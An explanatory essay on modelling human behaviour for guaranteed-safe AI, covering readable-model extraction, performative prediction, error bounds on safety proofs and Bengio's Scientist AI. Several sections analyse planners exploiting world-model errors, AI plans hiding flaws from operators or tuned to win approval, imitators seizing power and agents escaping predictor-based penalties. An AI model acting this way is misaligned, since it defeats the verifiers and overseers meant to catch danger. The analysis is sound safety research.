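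Researchers can also examine the internal activations of a large network that already predicts well. Binz and colleagues took brain scans of 94 people, who had each made 300 choices, and tried to predict the activity in each brain region from Centaur's activations. These predicted it better than Llama's activations did, and much better than the variables of a conventional cognitive model. Centaur's activations therefore contain information related to people's brain activity during choices, but the result doesn't identify which activations represent, for example, a remembered reward.

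Binz and colleagues suggest using *sparse autoencoders* for that. These are separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Suppose researchers examined a network that predicts whether pedestrians will cross, and found a feature that is active whenever the person in the clip is looking at the car. They could switch the feature off and see whether the predicted probability of crossing rises. If it did, they would have good evidence that the network uses gaze in clips like those they tried. The prediction might still depend on coat colour through features that nobody has labelled. The autoencoder used to find the feature also reproduces the network's activations only approximately, so its features may miss part of the computation.

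A verifier that used this network would still rely on the parts of it that no one has read. Extraction avoids that problem because the designer can delete the network once the readable model is finished.

### What extraction can miss

Many of these successes come from experiments with very few possible situations. In one, products differ only in which of four experts approve or reject them, so there are just 16 kinds of product and 120 different pairs, and a lookup table could cover the whole experiment. The Moral Machine has millions of dilemmas, but 42 numbers describe each one completely. Agrawal and colleagues claim that readable models can match black-box models only "if given structured features", and real street scenes do not come with such features. Lehmen and colleagues studied a richer task, reading computer code, but they only tested how well Centaur predicts people's answers and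 did not try to extract a readable model from it.

The procedure also has no built-in limit on length. Penalties for extra parameters, such as the AIC's, have little effect in a large dataset. In the Moral Machine study, the network had 3,000 parameters and still had a better AIC than the 22-weight model. A designer who wants a program that an engineer can check in a week has to set a length limit separately, and may have to accept some loss of accuracy.

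A more serious difficulty is that the readable model inherits errors from the reference network that comparing the two can't reveal. If pedestrians actually cross 30% of the time in some situation, and the readable model predicts 20% and the network 22%, the predictions differ by only 2 percentage points, although the readable model is off by 10. This discrepancy comes from the last term in the equation for comparison with the network. If neither model has information about phones, both will miss their effect in the same way, and the comparison won't show the error. Where the network has learned a false pattern, the procedure will instead report the readable model's correct prediction as a mistake.

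Rare events are especially easy to miss, because even a tenfold difference between the models' estimates of a very small probability barely changes the log-likelihood when the pedestrian waits. The script in the automated version, with its threshold of 0.05 nats, would select such a case only if somebody in the data had stepped out. A designer could compare the predicted probabilities directly on a logarithmic scale, but she would have to trust the network's estimate of an event that almost never appeared in its training data.

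The three starting programs in the automated study keep every probability between 0.00001 and 0.99999 to avoid numerical errors. This is harmless in the laboratory, but in a world model it would prevent the program from giving a collision-causing step a probability as low as one in a million.

### What would count as success on a street

A convincing demonstration would begin with a task that matters for safety and a network that predicts people's behaviour in it clearly better than existing readable models do. At the crossing, researchers could train the network on footage from some streets, extract a readable program, and freeze it. They would then film other streets and measure how much of the network's advantage over the existing models the program keeps on the new footage. Matching the network on the original streets would not be enough, because the program and the network might both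 have learned habits specific to those streets.

The researchers should also test whether people can read the program. They could plant errors in copies of it, such as a reversed effect of age or a missing check on whether the pedestrian has seen the car, and give traffic engineers a fixed time to find them. If the engineers missed most of the errors, the program would not be interpretable enough for an audit, even if each line looked clear.

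Finally, the program would have to predict accurately how often the event in the specification happens. Collisions are too rare to measure on a few streets, but researchers could compare the program's predictions with the rates of more common events that lead to them, such as people stepping out within 14 metres of a car and cars having to brake hard. A twofold error in those rates might be tolerable if the designer allows for it in the specification's risk limit, but a tenfold error would not be, even if the program's average score equalled the network's.

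## Do predictions hold once an AI system changes people's situation?

Footage from new streets can test a model of human behaviour on new people, but those people are still reacting to ordinary cars. A world model used for AI safety has to predict how people will react to the AI system, which may act in ways nobody has filmed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says in a footnote that the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift. A model that predicted past behaviour very well may then fail because people adapt, because its predictions affect what people do, or because the AI system picks the plans that the model misjudges.

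### People adapt to the system

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not rely on patterns in past economic data to predict the effects of a new policy, because those patterns depend on what people expected under the old one. For example, an unexpected rise in prices may lead firms to hire, because each mistakes it for higher demand for its own goods. But if a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, firms come to expect it and the extra hiring fades. This is a reason to use models that separate what people want from what they expect, since a new policy may change only their expectations.

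The same thing can happen at a crossing. Suppose waiting is worth 2 to a pedestrian, and crossing is worth 3 minus a penalty of 2 for the fear that the driver won't brake. In the noisily rational model with β = 3, she crosses 5% of the time. If she learns that automated cars always brake for people, the penalty disappears and she crosses 95% of the time. A network trained on footage of pedestrians facing human drivers would still predict 5%.

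The readable formula would do the same if the designer had entered the value of crossing as a single number, 1. Splitting that value into 3 and −2 lets the formula represent the change. But if everyone in the footage is equally afraid, a split of 1.5 and −0.5 fits the footage just as well, and it predicts that 18% will cross once the fear has gone.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a similar problem with human drivers, who might become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them. If a vehicle covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, that might suggest it fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions, but the estimate might no longer hold if other drivers changed their behaviour. The paper raises this only as a possibility, and the evidence from real roads is mixed.

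Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied 2,609 encounters that automated cars run by Waymo and Lyft recorded at American junctions where every approach has a stop sign. They measured the time between the first car leaving the point where the two paths met and the second car reaching it. Human drivers who went second left shorter gaps behind automated cars than behind other human drivers.

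| Data and manoeuvre | Average gap behind a human-driven car | Average gap behind an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing paths | 4.08 s | 3.83 s |
| Waymo, merging | 3.97 s | 3.43 s |
| Lyft, crossing paths | 4.68 s | 3.85 s |
| Lyft, merging | 4.62 s | 3.33 s |

The differences in the Lyft data are statistically clear. In the Waymo data, the difference for crossing paths could be due to chance, and the difference for merging is significant on only one of two tests.

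Rahmani and colleagues also calculated how hard the second car would have had to brake to avoid a collision. The required braking was high when Lyft's cars went second, but about the same for Waymo's cars as for human drivers. The researchers infer that human drivers often forced Lyft's cars to give way. If they are right, a model of human behaviour fitted around one company's cars may not hold around another's.

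However, drivers can leave shorter gaps without being aggressive. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that some braked late because they couldn't tell whether the automated car was giving way. They also cite Jiao and colleagues, who warn that data collected by automated cars may give a biased picture of the drivers around them. The recordings don't follow the same drivers over months, so they can't show whether anyone grew bolder with experience.

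Earlier research that Rahmani and colleagues review suggests the reaction depends on the driver. Zhao and colleagues found that only people who believed in the technology followed automated cars more closely. A model would therefore need data on what each driver believes about automated cars, which footage from before those cars arrived can't provide.

Crash records are more reassuring. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymo cars at a 40% lower rate than they did human-driven cars in the same areas and years. The study covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). If drivers there had become much more reckless around Waymo's cars, we would expect more of these collisions, although the cars' careful driving could have offset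 some of the recklessness.

### Predictions alter what they predict

People may also respond to a model's predictions, either directly or through an AI system's use of them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), gives two everyday examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, the prediction attracts drivers and the road becomes busy.

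The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a correct public forecast can exist. Let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows a forecast of $\hat y$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. A forecast comes true if

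$$\hat y = R(\hat y)$$

Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*. At least one exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. On a graph, the curve of $R$ starts on or above the diagonal $y = \hat y$ and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal.

Suppose a car slows down more when its model gives a higher probability that pedestrians will cross, and a slowing car encourages them to cross. If the model predicts that a share $\hat p$ will cross, the share that does is

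$$R(\hat p) = 0.05 + 0.6\,\hat p$$

Researchers first film cars that don't slow, see 5% of people cross, and train the model to predict 5%. With this model in use, the car slows a little and 8% cross. The model fit its training data exactly, but people now cross 1.6 times as often as it predicts. Retraining on new footage raises the prediction to 8%, and then 9.8% cross. After another round of retraining, 10.9% cross, and the rate gradually approaches the fixed point of 12.5%.

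Retraining works here because each round leaves only 60% of the previous error. If people react more strongly to the predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation service predicts that a share $\hat y$ of drivers will use a side road, and the actual share is then $0.9 - 1.2\,\hat y$, or zero if that is negative. A forecast of about 41% would come true. But if the service first predicts 50% and then uses each observed share as its next forecast, the actual share goes from 30% to 54% to 25%, and the swings grow until the road alternates between no drivers and 90% of them.

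Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if changing the model shifts people's behaviour by less than a limit, which depends on the formula used to score the model's errors. The resulting model is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would do better on the data produced by using this one.

Even so, a different model might do better once it was in use and had changed the data in its own way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data gives no reason to doubt them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can even be well calibrated to the outcomes it causes while having the largest possible expected error. (A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 10% of people cross in the cases where it gave crossing a probability of 0.1.)

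A stable model isn't necessarily safe. At the crossing, the final prediction is accurate, but 2.5 times as many people step into the road as before. The car is also going more slowly, so the collision risk may have risen or fallen, and the verifier has to calculate it for the new conditions.

The designer could avoid the repeated retraining by putting $R$ into the world model, so that the model describes how people respond to the car. The verifier could then calculate the 12.5% before anyone deploys the system. But someone has to estimate $R$, and footage of cars that never slow down shows only one point on it, $R(0) = 0.05$.

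### Planners seek out errors

Researchers usually test a model on a sample of situations, while a planner searches for the situation in which the model predicts the best result. Suppose an AI system considers 1,000 plans, and its world model estimates the risk of 990 of them correctly. It estimates almost no risk for the other 10, which are dangerous. The model is right about 99% of the plans, but a planner that picks the lowest estimated risk will choose one of those 10 unless another plan really is as safe as they appear.

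Errors like these can arise from ordinary footage. If the cars in it crept over a crossing only when nobody was near, a network might learn that people don't step out in front of creeping cars. A planner that uses this network may then make a car creep towards a crowd. The verifier won't flag this, because it calculates the risk inside the same world model.

Choosing any plan that passes a safety limit, instead of the one with the lowest risk, only partly solves the problem. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 plans really meet the limit, and the verifier passes both these and the 10 misjudged ones. A plan chosen at random from these 50 has a 20% chance of being dangerous, 20 times the model's overall error rate.

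More powerful planners are more likely to come across a plan that the model misjudges, because they examine more plans. If the model misjudges 1% of a very large set of plans, a search through 10 of them has about a 10% chance of including a misjudged one. The chance is 63% for 100 plans and 99% for 500.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses a closely related problem with safety specifications. Goodhart's law is often summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy measure of harm may track real harm in normal situations but stop doing so when an AI system tries to minimise that measure. The paper concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. The same reasoning applies to the human model, since its estimate of risk is also a measure that the planner tries to lower.

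One defence is to use several world models and judge each plan by the highest risk any of them predicts. A dangerous plan then gets through only if every model underestimates its risk. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but five networks trained on the same footage could all make the same mistake about creeping cars.

With a readable model, an auditor can also check why the chosen plan scores so well. If the model is a formula with few parameters, its mistakes are more likely to affect whole groups of similar plans than a few isolated ones. That makes the mistakes easier to find, but not necessarily less dangerous.

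### Do readable models transfer better?

If a readable model has captured something stable about people, such as a wish to avoid collisions, it should still predict well when conditions change. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this in robotics in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction). They simulated a robot car on a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes and a human driver behind. The robot did best if it merged into the left lane in front of the human, who would slow down to make room.

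The robot planned its moves with one of two kinds of human model. The theory-based model assumed that drivers pursue a few aims, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding other cars, and it learned how much weight drivers give each aim. The black-box model was a neural network that predicted the driver's movements directly. Both first learned from data on a person driving alone.

The theory-based model predicted from the start that the driver would react to a merging car, because it included avoiding collisions among her aims. The network had no data on such reactions, so the robot using it let her pass. Collecting more data while this robot drove did not help, because it never merged in front of anyone and so collected no examples of drivers making room. The network matched the theory-based model only when the researchers added data from a robot that already followed the best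 plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated driver in ways that broke the theory's assumptions. Some versions had blind spots or planned only one step ahead, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. When the researchers applied models trained on the original driver to these new drivers, the theory-based model did better overall.

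The model's success was partly luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than she did, so the robot merged in front of her. This happened to earn the robot a high score, because its planner looked only a short way ahead and would otherwise have produced too cautious a plan. In a safety proof, a false prediction that a driver will give way could make a dangerous merge appear safe.

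No real people took part, and the original simulated driver matched the theory exactly. The researchers expected that black-box models would usually overtake theory-based ones given enough data from the right situations.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022), a later study, used data from real people, though on gambles instead of driving. The data came from 14 papers and covered 44 groups of participants, who had stated the sure sum they considered equal in value to a gamble with two possible prizes. The study compared two readable theories, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two black-box algorithms. One of the algorithms, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees.

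When the researchers trained and tested the models on the same group, both black-box algorithms predicted more accurately than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. To make the results comparable, they divided each error by the lowest error any model reached when fitted directly to the test group, so a score of 1 is about the best possible.

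| Model | 81% forecast interval for the error on a new group |
|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 |

The two models transferred equally well in their best cases, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse than the other model's. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed this difference.

The difference came mainly from new gambles rather than new people. Thirty of the groups came from a study of people in different countries, who had all faced almost exactly the same gambles. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on these groups alone, the ranges of raw error were indistinguishable.

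They illustrate the reason with a made-up example. Suppose a model is trained on one fact, that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. It then has to value a gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and the right answer is $11. Expected utility theory, with its one parameter fitted to the first gamble, predicts almost $11. A decision tree trained only on the answer $3 predicts $3, although the new gamble always pays at least $10.

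The real data showed the same pattern. Three groups had seen gambles that offered the same two prizes and differed only in their probabilities. When the models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error on a new group averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. When they were trained on any other group, it was about 1.4 times as large.

These results favour readable, theory-based models when the training data covers few situations and the AI system will create others, and slightly favour black-box models when the situations stay the same and data is plentiful. Networks trained on a wide variety of situations may be a separate case. Centaur kept its accuracy on new experiments, although Oh and Gobet had no readable models to compare it with there.

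None of these studies tested what happens when real people respond to a new AI system. Andrews and colleagues point out that data from before and after a policy change would probably break their method's basic assumption that the old and new groups are like random draws from the same source. They suggest using many pairs of before-and-after datasets instead. For automated cars, that would mean filming many towns before and after the cars arrived, and checking how well models fitted to the earlier recordings predicted the later ones.

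### How small errors weaken a proof

Even a model that transfers well will sometimes be wrong, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for what this does to a proof. Suppose the specification covers $n$ steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model, the system will meet it in the real world with probability at least

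$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

This is the probability that the model is right at every step, in which case the proof applies. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, it is 0.37, so a model that is 99% reliable at each tenth-of-a-second step can support only a 37% guarantee over ten seconds of driving.

The true probability of staying safe may be much higher, because many errors do no harm, such as failing to predict that a pedestrian will stop to tie a shoelace. But a designer who wants model errors to add at most one in a million to the risk over the same 100 steps needs an ε of about one in 100 million.

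The formula requires a definition of "wrong". A model that gives crossing a probability of 0.30 when the true figure is 0.31 can't simply be called right or wrong. One solution is to define ε as the largest possible error in the model's probability for any event in the next step. Even an error of one percentage point then makes ε 0.01.

An average error rate isn't enough either, because the multiplication works only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. Suppose a model makes exactly one error in every run of 100 steps, at an unpredictable step. Its average error rate is 1%, but no run is free of errors, so the formula's figure of 37% would be wrong. If the model is instead wrong about one pedestrian in 100 at every step and right about the others, its average error rate is still 1%, but 99% of runs are free of errors.

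The hardest requirement is that ε must hold in the situations that the AI system brings about. For the planner with 1,000 plans, the model was wrong about 1% of the plans but certain to be wrong about the one the planner chose. Swamy and colleagues cite a related result that when a system acts on a learned model, the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, because a mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where the model makes more mistakes. Suppose a model errs once in 1,000 steps in familiar conditions. Over 100 steps, it would make 0.1 errors on average if conditions stayed familiar, but about 5 if it were wrong at every step from its first mistake onwards.

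Proving safety over a shorter period reduces $n$. With ε = 0.01, a guarantee for ten steps holds with probability at least 90%. But ten such guarantees in a row bring the probability back down to 37%, unless the system can detect as it runs that people are no longer behaving as the model predicted.

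## Would an accurate model of human behaviour be a general AI system?

One way to reduce ε is to build a more accurate model of people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* remarks in a parenthesis that a highly accurate and readable one "would constitute an AGI system", but gives no argument for this. The reasoning behind it is probably something like this:

1. People solve open-ended problems, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.
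2. Writing down a solution is behaviour, so an accurate model of human behaviour has to predict people's solutions.
3. To predict a solution that no one has written down yet, a model has to be able to find it.
4. The model can therefore do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, which makes it an AGI.

### Predicting the next line of a proof

Suppose a mathematician is halfway through proving a new theorem. A model has read her proof so far and must assign a probability to every possible next line. Most of her lines are routine, but the next one contains the idea that makes the proof work.

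A model that can imitate how mathematicians write, but can't find the idea the proof needs, might spread its probability evenly over a million plausible lines. It would score 13.8 nats on the line the mathematician writes (lower is better). A model that has found two ways to finish the proof might give that line a probability of 0.4 and score 0.9. Predicting this line accurately therefore does seem to require the ability to solve the problem.

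Anyone who can run the better model can also use it to produce proofs. Sampling lines from its own probabilities will produce the key line in 40% of attempts. Five attempts will include it at least once 92% of the time, and a proof checker can identify it. The weaker model would need about a million attempts.

But a model can have a high average score without this ability. If only one line in 1,000 needs a new idea, the weaker model's failures on those lines lower its average score by only 0.013 nats per line. The argument works only if "accurate" includes being accurate on the hardest lines.

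Predicting the next line is also easier than proving the theorem, because the mathematician has already done much of the work. A model that gives each of her next lines a probability of 0.9 has only a 0.5% chance of writing all 50 lines of her proof by itself. (With a proof checker and a few hundred attempts, that might still be enough.)

Predicting how one mathematician proves a theorem would not make a model a general AI system. Most people who try to prove the theorem will fail, and a model can predict their failure without knowing any mathematics. To be an AGI, it would have to predict what a great many people do at their best, in most kinds of intellectual work.

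### How much accuracy does a safety specification need?

A world model used for safety can often be much less ambitious. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that such a model need not predict everything, and that its predictions need not be precise.

A model of human behaviour may only have to cover a narrow task. A table of six averages can predict whether people cross a road, and it can't do anything else. That may be enough for a self-driving car, which affects pedestrians in only a few ways, but it is not enough for a chatbot. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a robust rule against harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the harm can depend on many kinds of facts. Users can apply a chatbot's advice to any problem they are working on, so the model of human behaviour would need to cover those problems too.

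Other specifications depend on averages, which are easier to predict than individuals. If each of a million households switches on a kettle with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the total will almost always be within 1,000 of 100,000. A grid operator can use that estimate without predicting which households will switch on a kettle. But suppose an AI system recommends different doses to different patients, and the specification limits each patient's risk. Predicting the average is then not enough, because the model could be right on average and badly wrong about the patients who receive the highest doses.

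Many specifications mention only a coarse event, such as whether an operator presses a stop button. The model then only has to give the probability of that event, not predict what the operator thinks or says. But even a coarse event can be hard to predict if it depends on a hard problem. Suppose an AI system submits a 40-page plan with a dangerous flaw on page 31, and the operator will press the button only if she finds the flaw. A confident prediction requires knowing how hard the flaw is to spot, which takes much of the ability needed to find it. Similarly, predicting whether a careful mathematician will eventually declare a conjecture true or false may be as hard as resolving the conjecture, even though there are only two possible answers.

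The designer can also accept a vague probability. If operators found the flaw in 120 of 200 similar plans, a model can predict 0.6 every time without examining page 31. As at the crossing, this reduces usefulness rather than safety, provided the model doesn't underestimate the risk. If the specification allows operators to miss at most one flaw in 1,000, a 60% detection rate is far too low, and the verifier would have to block plans that a more precise model might have shown to be safe. The 60% estimate may also be too high for future plans if the AI system searches for plans that people will approve.

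The claim that an accurate human model would be an AGI is therefore too broad. It doesn't hold for models of pedestrians at a crossing or of electricity demand. It is most convincing where safety depends on people checking difficult work, and where a cautious estimate of how well they check it would block nearly everything the AI system proposes.

### Predictors and imitators

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. An accurate model of human conversation would count as intelligent by this standard, because it could generate the machine's replies.

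The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that behaviour alone doesn't show whether something is intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of limited length and looks up what to say next. It could pass Turing's test without doing any reasoning.

Nobody could build this machine. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about $10^{1477}$ possible texts of 1,000 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a real predictor has to calculate its answers. Block's objection also doesn't affect the claim about AGI, which is defined here by the tasks a system can do. The objection matters more to an auditor who needs to know how a model reaches its predictions.

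Turing's game is easier than prediction in one respect, because the machine only has to write something a person might write, whereas a predictor has to give a high probability to what a particular person did write. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that prediction can therefore take more ability than the person has. His example is a list on the internet where each entry gives a number followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote "2021, 43, 47" could have started with 43 and 47 and multiplied them. A model that predicts from left to right is given 2021 first and has to factor it. With 300-digit primes, a computer can write such an entry almost instantly, but there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to predict how it ends.

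The example also shows that a model can fail to reach a noise ceiling because it lacks computation. Once the product is on the page, it determines the two primes, so the ceiling is a perfect score. More data about the person who wrote the list would not help a model reach it.

Human mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. A tired student may write 7 × 8 = 54 without any skill, but a model needs a lot of information about her to predict 54 instead of 56 or 58. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

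Yudkowsky concludes that the task language models are trained on is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that this compares a task with a level of ability. People also face tasks they could always do better, and doing almost anything perfectly is harder than doing something else well enough to get by. Yudkowsky then endorsed a more modest reading, that the training task still rewards improvement beyond human ability. The same is true of chess. This doesn't show how good any particular network will become, but it means a model could be an AGI and still be far from predicting people perfectly.

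*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares imitators and predictors as two ways of building capable systems. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. A predictor might, because someone can ask it what people would write under conditions that haven't occurred, such as after another twenty years of research. But it still could only produce what some conceivable human could.

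People also disagree about whether a system that only predicts can be general. Orr and colleagues call Centaur's generality partly an illusion, because it performs a single task, estimating the next token (a word or part of a word). *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this task to what the brain does according to one theory, which is learn by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If that theory is right, learning by prediction is compatible with general intelligence.

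### Is it safe to imitate people?

A model that can generate human behaviour can also imitate people. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person, which training works to prevent.

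Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. One comes from Yudkowsky and resembles the third step of the AGI argument. He argues that if a network can simulate people making plans, it must contain the ability to plan, and the part of the network that plans might discover that taking control is the best way to achieve its goals.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan without carrying it out. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments produces no computers until something sends the emails and makes the payments. They add that predicting people requires human planning, which they describe as good but a bit lazy, and which wouldn't use every available resource to guarantee success.

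Another argument, from David Krueger, is that a network might learn the rule "achieve this goal in the best possible way" instead of "achieve it as a human would", because the first is simpler. Cohen and Hutter think the data would rule this out, because even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to be sure of a result.

However, their basic argument has a gap. Nobody has ever had an easy opportunity to take control of all humanity, so no training data shows what people would do with one, and some people probably would take it. The argument is therefore more reassuring about extinction than about an imitator seizing power.

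Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied an imitator that can ask the person it imitates for help. They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. The imitator needs to ask for help less and less often.

These arguments don't extend to agents that pursue a reward. Cohen and Hutter regard advanced long-term planning agents of that kind as a serious extinction risk. Developers often penalise such an agent for departing too far from a predictive model, hoping to keep its behaviour close to what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can fail to control an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. So even a good predictor that is safe to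 consult may not reliably restrain another system.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would predict the behaviour of agents without being an agent itself. LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025, is developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and makes a formal case for its safety.

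The design first separates claims from facts in the training data. If a patient writes "I took one tablet" in her diary, the system records as fact only that she wrote it, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. The predictor is meant to explain what people write, including their goals and lies, without adopting those goals.

Training rewards the predictor only for matching the evidence, not for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariance*. For example, training would not reward the predictor for understating the risk of an overdose, even if doing so kept patients using a dosing program. Consequence-invariance may be hard to maintain when the predictor is repeatedly retrained in a changing world, because new data can contain the effects of its earlier answers.

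Separate code decides what to do with the predictions. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would increase the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.005 to 0.02, the log-odds rise by about 1.4. With a threshold of 1, the system withholds the answer.

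The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. For example, if a disaster requires 20 independent underestimates, each with an even chance of occurring, only about one predictor in a million will make all 20. Bengio and colleagues prove a more general bound, but it depends on the assumptions that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't happen to favour them. Errors with a common cause could make those assumptions harder to satisfy.

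LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its result as showing that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, but its proof covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents that other people build around it. The proof also measures safety against the best estimate the data allows, so it can't reveal a danger that the data doesn't show. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

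Scientist AI would be only partly interpretable. It could return a probability along with the intermediate statements it considered, such as "the patient thinks two small tablets equal one large one". An auditor could dispute that statement, but a neural network would still supply its probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places an earlier version of this approach mainly at level 2 of its scale of world models.

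TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the proposed safety guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. If the agent were an AGI, the guardrail would presumably need similar knowledge and reasoning ability. Bengio hopes it could have these without having goals.

In September 2026, LawZero announced C$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development. The case for it is therefore mainly theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues have proposed experiments to test their assumptions.

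### More capable systems can be less like people

General ability may not be enough to predict people well, even if it is necessary. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a collection of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Oh and Gobet took their eighteen new experiments from the same collection.

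They compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had been through *post-training*. This further training turns a base model into a useful assistant, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or reason step by step.

One experiment shows why an accurate model of human behaviour might differ from a general AI system. Participants judge whether compound words exist in English. In a sample transcript, a participant presses the key for "does not exist" when she sees "seaplane". A model that has learned to give correct answers will probably predict the other key.

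Post-training made models worse at predicting people's behaviour in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The average drop was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. Researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect, but the drop appeared in all three model families tested.

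The loss has also grown over time. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, where people often give answers that an assistant's training discourages.

Overconfidence could explain part of the loss, because people's choices vary and post-trained models often give nearly all their probability to one answer. It doesn't explain all of the loss, because Binz and colleagues found that models' most probable answers also matched people's choices less often after post-training, which overconfidence alone would not cause.

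They also gave the models information about each participant, including age, gender, nationality and education where available. This hardly changed how well the models predicted individuals, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. A designer therefore can't assume that describing a particular patient to a capable model will let it predict her behaviour.

More training doesn't always make a model less like people. On new tasks, Centaur predicted human behaviour better than its base model did, with an average gain of 0.28. The effect of training seems to depend on whether it rewards correct answers or the answers people give.

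These results show that greater ability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can become a better assistant while becoming a worse model of people. They don't refute the argument about the mathematician, which is that accuracy requires ability. Predicting familiar experiments accurately doesn't take much general ability, since small models can match much larger ones. But most of these experiments don't involve people solving open-ended problems, so they can't show how much ability a model would need to predict a new proof.

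### How the 2024 remark reads now

In 2024, the claim that an accurate model of human behaviour would be an AGI was a reason to doubt that anyone could build such a model soon. By late 2026 it is a much weaker reason, because general-purpose language models can write software, answer questions in most academic subjects and help with mathematical research. People disagree about whether any of these models is an AGI, partly because they define the term differently. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio described progress towards intelligent machines as "beyond our expectations".

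*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. It argues that if such a system is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model should be possible too. Where the plans depend on people, that model would have to include people.

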